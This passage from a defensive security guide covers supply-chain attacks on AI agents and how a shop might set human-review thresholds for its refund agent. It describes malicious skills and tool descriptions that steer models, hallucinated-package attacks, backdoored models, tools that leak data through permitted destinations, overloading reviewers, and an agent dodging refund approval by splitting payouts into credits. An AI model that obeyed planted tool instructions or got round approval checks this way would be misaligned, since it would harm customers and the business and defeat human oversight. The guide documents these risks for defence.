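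Skills have caused trouble on a larger scale. In February 2026, Koi reported 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, and 335 of them appeared to belong to one campaign (Underhill, 2026, *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*). ClawHub then added automatic scanning, but between February and May Unit 42 found five malicious skills that the scanning had not blocked. Two delivered programs that steal data from Macs, and one was in a file too large for many scanners to process. Another told agents to pool cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet. The fifth gave financial advice from a list that it downloaded from the publisher at every use, so the publisher could change the advice after approval. ClawHub deleted all five.

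The security firm AIR tested this last weakness in June with its own harmless skill. After the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, AIR swapped the content behind the skill's link. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports AIR's claim that the skill reached 26,000 agents. AIR sells security products, but Hoppe found the skill's file, submission and review on GitHub.

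Other attackers have waited for a skill to become popular before adding malicious code. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes Zenity Labs research on copied skills that later gained code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, although the number of victims may be much smaller. Malicious tools can also carry well-known names. Cursor's *Security notice* of 29 October 2026 disclosed a malicious version of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's own marketplace. Anthropic had not made this version, which affected at most 5,000 users.

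### Package names that a model invented

Coding agents often choose and install packages as they work, and some of the packages they name don't exist. An attacker can register a malicious package under such a name and wait for an agent or developer to install it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on nearly 200,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript that the models wrote. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so a malicious package registered under one of those names could reach users of several providers.

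Attackers don't yet seem to use this route much. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

Churilov didn't test agents that look up packages before installing them. A lookup would catch an unregistered package name, but not one that an attacker has already registered. It is safer to let agents install only from a repository of approved packages.

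The shop's refund scripts can't install anything, so the shop is mainly exposed on the machines where staff use coding agents to work on the harness. Those machines should use the shop's own package repository and block the public registries. If an agent then requests a package name it invented, the request fails, and a person can find out what the agent was looking for.

### A signed tool that leaked through a permitted destination

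A carefully chosen tool from the right publisher can still contain hidden code. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls everything in a signed release, including its dependencies and later updates. The tool has a valid signature and does its advertised job, so it passes both signature checks and functional tests. The paper considers only data leaks, not other kinds of damage.

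The main example is a tool that extracts text from scanned documents. It is allowed to send invoices to an outside text-recognition service, but not personnel or board papers. Hidden code in the tool kept data from personnel and board papers it had processed earlier and added that data to its next invoice request.

Aun and colleagues ran this tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, an open-source defence from Meta that limits which files and destinations a tool can reach. In its strongest configuration, MCPGuard blocked a direct connection to an unlisted server in every trial. But under all seven configurations, the hidden data still got out in every trial because it was inside a request to a permitted destination. MCPGuard worked as designed, since it controls where a tool can connect but doesn't control which documents each request contains.

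They also used a language model to generate malicious versions of a note-reading tool, 91 of which leaked data when nothing stopped them. An egress allowlist stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's own server but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted server. These proportions reflect how the researchers built the set, so they don't show how often real attackers use each route.

Their proposed defence, "germline execution", limits the data that each run of the tool receives:

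1. At installation, the system verifies the signature and starts the tool in a confined process that never receives user data.
2. For each call, the deployer's policy determines which data each destination may receive.
3. The system makes a disposable copy of the clean process for each group of destinations with the same permissions, and gives it only the data that group may receive.
4. A broker outside the tool sends each request, and accepts it only from the copy assigned to that destination.
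5. The system deletes the copies when the call ends.

In the example, the copy that contacts the text-recognition service has never held the personnel papers. The table shows how often data leaked in 153 attack runs. Rows two to four each add a control to the setup in the row above.

| Defence | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Valid signature from the expected publisher | 114 (74.5%) |
| Labels that record how sensitive each output is | 108 (70.6%) |
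| Limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| A new process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |
| Disposable copies, each holding all of the call's data | 9 (5.9%) |
| Disposable copies, each holding only permitted data | 0 |

A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, which was 2 to 28 times faster than restarting the tool. A call that needed three copies took about 97 milliseconds. Four official MCP servers ran unmodified and gave the same output in 780 calls, except for clock times.

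Aun and colleagues also prove that the design prevents unauthorised data from reaching a destination, on five assumptions:

- Each copy can communicate only with the broker, and copies run one at a time.
- The clean process contains no user data.
- The kernel, broker, data labels and signature check all work correctly.
- Every destination may see the call's arguments and the names of its files.
- Each reply from a destination carries the label of the most sensitive data that destination may receive.

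A sixth assumption, about clocks and random numbers, matters only when the system collects evidence that a tool misbehaved. The fourth assumption could easily fail, because customers often put their names in file names. The proof doesn't cover data hidden in the timing of requests or harmful commands that carry no data, such as deletions. The researchers wrote or generated the attacks themselves and detected leaks by searching for planted markers, so the zero in the table applies only to those tests.

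The shop doesn't need this system for its PDF reader, because the reader's single-use sandbox already stops hidden code from collecting data from several customers or sending it anywhere. The code could still return false text or instructions aimed at the model.

### Lists that cover models, prompts and permissions

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) argues that current SBOM standards don't fully describe AI systems, because models and datasets raise new questions about origin and compliance. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models and datasets to the inventory. For agents, *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) argues that the most important missing entry is what the system is allowed to do.

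The table combines fields from several proposals.

| Part | Fields to add | A change the shop could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, and a digest of the weights or a statement from the provider | The provider replaces the model behind the same name |
| Prompts and skills | Digest of each file, its version and its dependencies | Someone edits the refund instructions |
| Tool interface | Description, parameters, and which parameters are high-risk | A tool gains a free-text field for a recipient |
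| Permissions | Files, destinations and actions the tool may use | The PDF reader asks for network access |
| Controls | Checks on inputs, approval steps and logging | An update removes a check on recipients |

Much of this has been proposed but not built. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "agent bill of materials" with most of the model and permission fields, but offers no standard or working tool. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) generates a list of an agent's skills in CycloneDX format, which existing vulnerability software can read. The SPDX format has included profiles for AI and datasets since version 3.0, but *AIGen* (Pepe, 2026) reports that few tools can fill them in automatically. OWASP's bill-of-materials generator for models on Hugging Face can't list anything the publisher left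 out, because it uses what the publisher provides, such as the model card, licence and configuration (*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, 2026).

Hao and Tan tested their own proposal, the Semantic MCP-BOM, which records most of the tool-interface and control fields in the table. It also records whether each tool reads protected data or sends data out, and can include a log of how data moved between tools. They checked for four kinds of weakness, including unrestricted recipients and missing logs. Checks using the semantic fields found all 12 weaknesses in the 24 cases but also raised 9 false alarms. Checks using a plain component list found none, because it has no fields for these problems.

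The check did little better than flagging every case. It flagged 21 of the 24 cases, and flagging all 24 would have found the same 12 weaknesses with only three more false alarms.

Hao and Tan then improved the servers, and the number of findings fell from 27 to 16. They also calculated a risk score:

residual risk = exposure × (1 − control coverage)

Exposure measures the sensitive functions a server offers, and control coverage is the share of them with suitable controls. For the email server, exposure stayed at 14 while coverage rose from 25% to 70%, so the score fell from 10.5 to 4.2. The weights were set by hand, and a control improves a server's score even if it doesn't stop attacks. In the document workflow, the attack success rate rose from 8.3% to 25% even though the score fell. The success rate fell in the other two workflows.

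The shop should therefore use such a list to compare one release with the next, not to judge whether a tool is safe. A small file next to the SBOM is enough for six tools.

### The vetting procedure

The security firm Bishop Fox recommends that organisations treat community packages as untrusted by default, review them before adoption and keep approved versions in an internal registry. For the shop, the procedure could be:

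1. **Keep an owned registry.** It lists every approved tool, skill and model, with a named owner for each. The harness loads nothing else.
2. **Confirm the publisher.** Staff contact the company through its official website and ask which package and repository it maintains.
3. **Read everything that reaches the model.** This includes descriptions, parameter names and skill files. Staff reject a skill that fetches further instructions while it runs.
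4. **Pin the whole environment and the descriptions.** The registry stores a digest of the installed files and a copy of the tool list. The harness gives the model the stored descriptions, not whatever the server sends that day.
5. **Run a trial on false data.**
6. **Review every change.** If the files, descriptions, parameters or permissions differ from the approved ones, the harness disables the tool until its owner has reviewed them.

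Step 4 covers the whole environment because a tool's dependencies can change even when its version is fixed. In *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, Zorz (2026) describes a server at the security company Corelight that ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although its version never changed. The launcher ignored the project's lockfile and downloaded current dependencies whenever it rebuilt the environment. Of 35 servers Corelight reviewed, 23 had recommended installations that could pull in new dependencies in a similar way.

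Corelight then installed five servers from lockfiles, started them directly and turned off their update checks. The installed packages did not change over two weeks and 457 starts. Pinned software stops receiving security fixes, so Corelight's James Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw that let four major coding agents install a different plugin from the pinned one, so the digest check has to examine what the harness installed.

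Automated review can help with step 6. Docker has Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex examine each proposed update to its catalogue of MCP servers, and a person makes the final decision. The code under review may contain text that manipulates the reviewing agent, so the agent should run in a sandbox without credentials.

Neither reading the code nor running a trial is reliable on its own. Aun and colleagues tried both on 52 signed releases with hidden code. An automatic scan flagged only one release when the code was obfuscated, and a trial of three calls with decoy data flagged 28. The trial missed code that stayed dormant or waited for a particular document. A longer, more varied trial should catch more, but the tool still needs its sandbox afterwards.

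### The PDF reader's registry entry

Suppose the supplier has released version 2.4.2 with the repaired `pagefonts` library, and the release has passed the admission gate. The numbers below are starting values.

| Item | Approved value |
|---|---|
| Owner | The manager of the support systems |
| Software | One image digest, with every dependency inside and no downloads at start-up |
| Description | "Returns the text of one PDF attachment" |
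| Parameters | The attachment's random identifier, and nothing else |
| Data it receives | One attachment from the current ticket |
| Data it returns | At most 200 KB of plain text, which the harness treats as untrusted |
| Permissions | No network, credentials or lasting files |
| Trial | 200 fake attachments, each with a unique marker |
| Next review | After any change, or in six months |

The fake attachments should resemble real ones, with scanned pages, different languages and a range of dates. Some should contain instructions to the model, so that the shop can test how the whole agent responds. The reader passes if it returns the expected text, never returns a marker from another attachment and never tries to open a network connection. The sandbox would block the connection, but the attempt itself is suspicious in a PDF reader with no declared need for the network. A malicious file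 can also compromise a reader that was safe when installed. Aun and colleagues cite a 2025 entry in the US vulnerability database for pdfminer.six, a PDF library in which a crafted PDF could run an attacker's code.

Now suppose version 2.5.0 adds a parameter for the address of an outside text-recognition service, and its description includes an instruction for the model to use that service for all scanned pages. The signature and SBOM checks pass, but the parameter and description differ from the stored ones, so the harness keeps using 2.4.2. The owner could decline the update, or accept it but have the shop set the address instead of the model. If the owner accepts, the proxy would need a new entry for the service. The shop should still send only one attachment to each microVM, so that hidden code couldn't add another customer's document to the request.

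### Remote tools and hosted models

If the supplier ran the PDF reader on its own servers, the shop would have no image to check or isolate, and would have to send the supplier every attachment. The supplier could also change the code at any time without changing the tool's description or parameters. A local copy is therefore better for customers' documents. An organisation that has to use a remote service can still make some checks.

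| Check | Remote tool | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The expected server and account | The expected provider and account |
| Declared version | Digest of the tool list at the start of each session | Model identifier in every response |
| Behaviour | Known inputs every day, compared with earlier outputs | A fixed set of test tickets every week and before any planned change |
| Data use | Decoy customers with email addresses used nowhere else | The same, plus limits on the fields in each request |
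| Contract | Notice of changes, and limits on how long the supplier keeps data | Dated model versions, and notice before the provider retires one |

A message to a decoy address would suggest that someone had leaked or misused the data, but receiving no messages is only weak evidence that the data is safe. The organisation should also assume that any reply from a remote tool may contain anything the tool has previously received. Aun and colleagues tested this rule on a remote tool that remembered earlier data. The rule stopped both of the tool's leaks, but with an honest tool it blocked three public posts, while a looser rule blocked one.

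Hosted models can change as well. Churilov requested DeepSeek V3.2 through a general name that the provider can reassign, and some responses listed the model as deepseek-v4-flash, so the model may have changed during the study. The shop should use a dated version if the provider offers one, and alert staff when the identifier in a response changes. Even an unchanged identifier is only a claim by the provider. The *Systematic Survey* suggests that providers sign a statement linking each model to a versioned service, which would make that claim easier to audit.

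A model's answers vary, so the weekly test should compare error rates instead of exact wording. The shop could run 100 test tickets and count how often the agent requests the wrong refund or follows an instruction in an attachment. If the error rate rises from 2% to 8%, staff should run more tickets before attributing the rise to the model, since a difference that size can occur by chance.

The shop can pin a downloadable model by digest, but its weights may have been harmful from the start. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), researchers planted backdoors in models for web browsing and tool use, so that a particular trigger caused harmful behaviour. The input filters, anomaly detection and model audits they tried were ineffective. A shop that runs its own model therefore needs the same limits on refunds, data and network access as one that rents a model.

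## Setting the threshold for human review

None of the controls described so far can show whether the customer's kettle arrived broken. A person who compares the photograph with the order often can, but the shop can't afford to have someone check everything its agent does. It needs a review threshold, a rule for which proposed actions must wait for a person's approval. Some actions should wait whatever their size. For refunds and other actions with a measurable loss, the shop can compare the cost of a review with the loss the review is likely to prevent.

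### Actions that always need attention

A high-impact action is one whose effect is costly, hard to reverse, regulated or felt outside the organisation. The shop can find most of them with five questions:

| Question | Example from the shop |
|---|---|
| Is it hard to reverse? | Deleting a customer's order history |
| Does it have legal effect? | Admitting in an email that a product was unsafe |
| Does it reach someone new outside the shop? | Sending order details to a courier or a bank |
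| Does it remove audit records? | Deleting the log of yesterday's refunds |
| Does it change the agent's own permissions? | Raising the agent's refund limit |

The legal effect of an action can matter more than the sum involved. OpenAI's invoice agent could stay within its payment limit and still commit the company to a contract. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) discusses a tribunal ruling that held Air Canada liable for its chatbot. A careless promise in an email could therefore cost the shop money even if the agent never requested a refund.

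The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give an example of how audit records can be lost. A malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs. The agencies' rule that a person must approve any log deletion would give the reviewer a chance to stop it.

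The agencies also recommend prohibiting agents from changing their own permissions. The shop should block requests to change permissions or delete logs without sending them for human review. A support agent has no good reason to make either request, and a tired reviewer might approve one.

The shop's list should name specific actions, since reviewers may disagree about what counts as risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had language models play three reviewers and judge 125 actions by a coding agent. The "cautious" reviewer labelled 45 actions safe, and the "pragmatic" one labelled 87 safe. These reviewers were simulated, but two employees could disagree about a "risky" email in the same way.

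### How published lists compare

The agent framework from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, includes a rule on human approval, which LatticeFlow's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* reproduces. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, has a broader list. The table compares both with the examples from the six agencies and OpenAI.

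| List | Actions that need approval or another independent check |
|---|---|
| Six agencies | System resets, network egress, deletion of critical records |
| GovTech | Financial transactions, data deletion, external communications, system configuration changes |
| IMDA | High-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has chosen to approve |
| OpenAI | Sending funds, changing records, contacting customers |

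The biggest difference concerns money. The agencies' three examples include no payments, while GovTech's list covers financial transactions in general. If the shop followed GovTech's or OpenAI's list literally, it would have to check every refund and every email, and the agent would save much less work. IMDA is more flexible. It gives payments as an example of an irreversible action but also describes agents that need approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a preset amount.

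IMDA's category of unusual behaviour is a useful addition because it can catch actions that nobody thought to list. IMDA gives the example of an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. In the shop, a customer's third refund in a month could count as unusual even if all three were small.

GovTech's framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) recommend rating each risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood, then adding controls for those that reach a chosen minimum on both. In one of their invented examples, a company sets the minimums at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so 10 of a research agent's 38 risks need added controls. The ratings can help the shop find actions that need a rule, but they don't show how large a refund should be before someone checks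 it.

### Thresholds that companies have published

IMDA's framework also describes how several companies decide what their agents may do alone. Dayos, which automates business software, uses an agent for its own IT support. The company scored each type of ticket by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of tickets | Examples | Rule |
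|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent acts once the user confirms, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | An engineer approves each action |
| 10% | Production deployments, permission changes | The agent doesn't act |

Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, which is debatable. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset doesn't undo whatever the impostor did in between.

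Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, which lasts for one session. Approval for a command can be permanent, although the system requires it again if a later version looks suspicious. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, limits its payroll agent's monthly bank transfer to base salaries plus a margin. A limit like this works well when the organisation knows roughly what the total should be.

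None of the three accounts gives an amount of money or the losses its limits were based on, so the shop has to work out its own figure.

### The break-even rule

The shop's agent has so far been limited to refunds of up to £100. Suppose the shop starts selling ovens and wants the agent to handle larger refunds, with a person approving those above a certain amount.

Let *p* be the chance that a refund is bad and *L* the loss if a bad refund goes ahead. Without review, the expected loss is *p·L*. A reviewer catches a bad refund with probability *d*, so review reduces the expected loss by *p·d·L*.

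Review also has two costs. The reviewer's time costs *c*. The reviewer will also refuse some good refunds by mistake. A refund is good with probability 1 − *p*, the reviewer wrongly refuses a fraction *f* of good refunds, and each wrong refusal costs *B*. Review therefore pays when

*p·d·L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f·B*

and the two sides are equal when

*L* = (*c* + (1 − *p*)·*f·B*) / (*p·d*)

The shop has no records yet, so these values are assumptions:

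| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that a refund is bad | 0.5% |
| *d* | Chance that the reviewer catches a bad refund | 70% |
| *c* | Cost of one review | £2 |
| *f* | Share of good refunds that the reviewer wrongly refuses | 2% |
| *B* | Cost of a wrong refusal, such as a second round of emails | £5 |

A review costs £2 + 0.995 × 0.02 × £5, or about £2.10. Dividing this by 0.005 × 0.7 gives a threshold of about £600. On average, reviewing the £34.20 kettle refund would save 12 pence, far less than the review costs, while reviewing a £1,500 oven refund would save £5.25.

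The loss can be smaller than the refund. If the agent refunds £55.80 when it should have refunded £34.20, the shop loses only £21.60. Treating the full refund as the loss is simpler and slightly cautious.

Other researchers have derived similar rules that include fewer costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, assume that the reviewer is always right, which would give the shop a threshold of £400. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for errors that remain after review, which raises the threshold to £571. The cost of wrong refusals accounts for the remaining difference.

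Review at these rates would raise the shop's share of wrong decisions from 0.5% to about 2.15%, because the reviewer would miss 0.15% that are bad refunds and wrongly refuse another 2%. Large refunds still justify a review because a wrong refusal costs only £5. If the aim is accuracy alone, the reviewer has to be very good. In an environmental case study, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) predicted that passing cases to a reviewer would help only if the reviewer was right about 93% of the time, and its experimental results matched the prediction.

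The threshold depends heavily on some of the assumptions:

| Change to one assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | £600 |
| Reviewers catch 35% of bad refunds | £1,200 |
| 0.1% of refunds are bad | £3,000 |
| 3% of refunds are bad | £100 |
| A review costs £4 | £1,171 |
| A wrong refusal costs £50 | £856 |

If overload halves the share of bad refunds that reviewers catch, the threshold doubles. Under the formula, the shop would then stop reviewing refunds between £600 and £1,200, although those refunds are no safer than before. Reducing the reviewers' workload or adding another reviewer would be better.

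### Reviewer capacity

If the shop has 40 refunds a day and someone spends three minutes on each, reviewing them all takes two hours and, at £2 each, costs £80. At the assumed rates, the reviewer would see a bad refund about every five days and catch one about every seven. After a holiday sale, 160 refunds would take eight hours, which is more than one person can review carefully in a day.

Turan simulated an overloaded human reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set capacity, after which reliability fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 42% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent 64% of all actions, and 57% got through when the reviewer was sent every action.

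The simulation used no real reviewers, and its main result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Its actions were also deliberately hard to judge, so the percentages don't apply to refunds. It does show why sending more actions to an overloaded reviewer can reduce safety. An attacker could cause that overload on purpose. In another of Turan's simulations, a malicious action among 50 harmless ones got through 40% of the time when the system sent 88% of routine actions for review. When the system sent 26%, the attack failed with 50 harmless actions but began to succeed beyond about 100.

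The decision to require a review should therefore account for the delay to everything else in the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this delay and finds that a check is worthwhile only when the chance of an error exceeds a threshold that depends on how busy the reviewers are. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer, risk level and period. When requests exceed that load, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The shop could set the limit at 60 reviews per person per day and let the rest wait until morning.

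*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* shows that reviewers who can handle only a limited number of cases should take those with the largest expected saving, which aren't always the largest refunds. Suppose 5% of refunds to accounts whose email address has just changed are bad. Reviewing a £300 refund to such an account would prevent an average loss of £10.50, compared with £3.15 for a £900 refund to an ordinary account. The break-even threshold for accounts with a new email address would be only £60.

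### Why the agent's confidence can't replace the threshold

The agent could estimate the risk of each refund itself, but models vary widely in how readily they refer decisions to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films, and information about the likely accuracy of a prediction. Each model could act on its prediction or refer the decision to a person. GPT-5-mini referred about half of its decisions when the likely accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. In 66% of the conditions, the models overestimated their own accuracy.

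When the researchers told GPT-5-mini what mistakes cost and let it reason for longer, the share of its decisions that matched the best policy rose from 65% to 87%. The shop would probably use a more capable model than those tested, so it should measure that model's behaviour and repeat the test whenever it changes models.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the agent ask for human review whenever its confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds its spending limit. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance from authors at AWS and the SANS Institute to send high-impact actions to a person whatever the confidence score. The shop's agent should be able to request an extra review when it is unsure, but its confidence should never cancel a review, because a hostile ticket could make it confident about a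 false claim.

### Where the break-even rule fails

The formula assumes that the chance of a bad refund doesn't depend on the threshold. Once dishonest customers learn that nobody checks refunds below £600, they have a reason to claim £590. Refunds just below the threshold could then be much riskier than average. Keeping the threshold private helps a little, but customers could work it out by making repeated claims.

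An agent could also get around a rule that covers only `issue_refund`. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a support agent that replaces one large refund with several small credits, or with an account upgrade worth money. It proposes tying approval to the ability to pay out value through any tool. If the shop later lets its agent issue vouchers, the vouchers should count towards the same threshold.

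Small losses can also add up without any fraud. If a new model version overpaid every refund by £5, no single error would look serious, and the errors would continue until somebody noticed. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) simulated five customer-service situations and counted wrongly refused requests as losses. A fixed cap reduced the average loss only from $302 to $287. A gate with a tight risk budget reduced it to $13 but allowed the agent only a fifth of its possible authority.

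The shop also starts out with little idea of how many refunds are bad. According to a formula in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, it would need to check 598 refunds thoroughly and find no bad ones to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%. After 100 clean refunds, the rate could still be almost 3%, which would put the threshold at about £100. The formula assumes that the refunds are independent, so the shop would learn less from ten claims by one group of fraudsters than from ten unrelated claims.

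Finally, some losses have no sensible price. If the agent tells a violent former partner where a customer lives, the shop can't give *L* a value to compare with £2.10. The same paper proves that a weighted average can favour a system that performs worse on a critical measure, and recommends a separate limit for each critical kind of error. Such disclosures belong on the shop's list of actions that always need review, or among those the agent can't take at all.

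### Cumulative limits

A threshold for single refunds needs to be combined with limits on total refunds. With a £600 threshold, ten refunds of £590 would cost the shop £5,900 without anyone reviewing them. The shop could let the agent pay up to £600 per ticket, £600 per customer in 30 days and, as before, £1,000 a day in total. Any refund that would exceed one of these limits goes to a person for review.

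| How the ten refunds arrive | Limit that applies | Paid without review |
|---|---|---|
| On one ticket | £600 per ticket | £590 |
| On ten tickets from one customer in a month | £600 per customer | £590 |
| From ten customers on one day | £1,000 a day | £590 |
| From ten customers on ten consecutive days | None of the three | £5,900 |

The last row needs another rule, such as a limit of two unreviewed refunds above £300 in any seven days. This would reduce the £5,900 to £2,360. In every case, the reviewer should see the running total, because without it the tenth £590 refund looks ordinary.

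The refund service, which holds the payment key, should keep these totals and add each refund before paying it. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both pass because they are checked against the same old total. The limit per customer should also cover accounts that share a card or delivery address, because one person can open several accounts.

The payment provider may offer a second layer of protection. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes rules that require approval when a refund exceeds a set amount, when an action uses an API key labelled as an agent's, or when too many requests arrive within a set period. These rules would still apply if someone took over the shop's refund service. By default, only administrators can create or change them.

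Cumulative limits will delay refunds for some honest customers. On a busy day, the agent could reach £1,000 by lunchtime, and every later refund would wait for a member of staff. If the limit delays honest refunds several times a week, the shop should consider raising it. A sudden jump in refunds needs a different response. The guidance from AWS and SANS recommends automatically suspending an agent that crosses this kind of threshold.

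### Starting strict and revising the threshold

For the first month, a person should approve every refund. At 40 refunds a day, this gives the shop 800 decisions in 20 working days. If the average refund is £30, the reviews will cost about £1,600 more than they save, but the shop needs the data to set a sensible threshold.

Suppose four of the 800 refunds turn out to be bad, including any that staff discover later by inspecting returned goods or noticing repeat claims. That is 0.5%, which would again give a threshold of £600. With only four cases, however, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1%, and the threshold would then be about £260. The shop could therefore start with these rules:

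| Proposed action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Refund of up to £250 | The agent pays it within the cumulative limits, and staff check one in four afterwards |
| Refund above £250 | A person approves it |
| Refund above £60 within a week of a change to the account's email address | A person approves it |
| Email that follows an approved template | The agent sends it |
| Email that admits fault, promises compensation or answers a legal threat | A person approves it |
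| Deletion of records or a change to the agent's permissions | The authorisation layer denies it |
| Any action that needs approval when no reviewer is available | It waits |

The limits per ticket and per customer should also fall to £250. The refund service should choose the one-in-four sample at random, so that neither the agent nor a customer can predict which refunds staff will check. These checks come too late to stop a payment, but they are the only way to learn what happens below the threshold. For each sampled refund, staff should record the amount, the type of claim, their decision and anything they learn later. Refusals that staff reverse after a complaint help to estimate the rate of wrong refusals.

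After three months, the agent would have handled about 2,600 refunds, and staff would have checked around 650 of those below £250. The results might look like this:

| Refund | Checked | Bad | Break-even threshold at that rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under £100 | 400 | 2 (0.5%) | £600 | Keep sampling |
| £100 to £200 | 200 | 2 (1%) | £300 | Keep sampling |
| £200 to £250 | 50 | 4 (8%) | £37 | Review every refund |

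The overall rate of 1.2% would have hidden the problem in the last row, where people may have learned to claim just under £250. The shop should lower the threshold to £200 at once and check whether the four claims share a source. False claims may then move below £200, so staff should check a larger share of refunds just under the new threshold.

Raising the threshold should take more evidence than lowering it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends choosing a threshold with one set of records and testing it on another, without relaxing it after seeing the test errors. The shop could choose a new threshold from one quarter's records, test it on the next quarter's and require two people to approve the change. A new model, tool or type of product can make the old records a poor guide, so the shop should go back to reviewing every affected refund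 until it has enough new records to judge by.

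## Running reviews that catch bad actions

The £600 break-even threshold is based on the assumption that a reviewer catches 70% of bad refunds. In recent studies of people approving agents' actions, reviewers caught between about 14% and 76% of bad actions. The share depended partly on how many requests each person handled and what the screen showed, both of which the shop can control.

### Evidence of approval fatigue

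Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as the number of requests grows. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Its operating-system sandbox then cut prompts by 84%. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. Most commands are harmless, and if 0.5% of the shop's refunds are bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they do scrutinise some requests. To measure attention, researchers need to know which requests were bad.

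Anthropic tested human review with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was making the case for an automated alternative, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Low stakes might explain a low refusal rate throughout, but they explain the fall less easily.

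*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. The reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, approved more because of a growing backlog, or stopped looking carefully. Yu and colleagues favour the last explanation, because reviewers whose approvals rose also tended to write fewer comments. But the study did not measure code quality, so the agents may have improved.

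People also approve unrequested actions that look helpful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a lounge pass, went beyond the user's request.

| How people gave permission | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
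| They approved or refused all 18 actions | 60% |
| They decided on ten actions that a model had flagged, including all seven unrequested ones | 54% |
| They first wrote rules to allow, ask about or forbid each type of action | 40% |

The model flagged every unrequested action, but people then approved nearly half of them. In the third group, 81% of the rules were "ask", which only postponed the decision. People in that group approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were later asked about. Yan did not assign everyone in that group at random, so its result is less certain.

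Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. People readily found defects that caused a visible failure, but often missed those that didn't, while feeling highly confident. A bad refund is more like a defect with no visible failure, because the payment goes through normally.

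*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most experiments on human oversight use artificial tasks and indirect measures. None of the studies above tested trained staff on refunds, so the shop has to measure how well its own reviewers perform.

### Older research on automation

The problem is much older than AI agents. In 1983, Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise the skills they need when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents now have the same effect on the people who oversee them. Research since Bainbridge has also documented the automation bias that the EU AI Act warns about.

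Studies from 2010 to 2013 found that few people read Android's permission screens and that many accepted familiar consent dialogs out of habit. Security analysts who receive too many alarms have a similar problem, known as alert fatigue. These earlier findings make the recent results less surprising, but they don't show what share of bad actions reviewers at the shop would catch.

### The review, step by step

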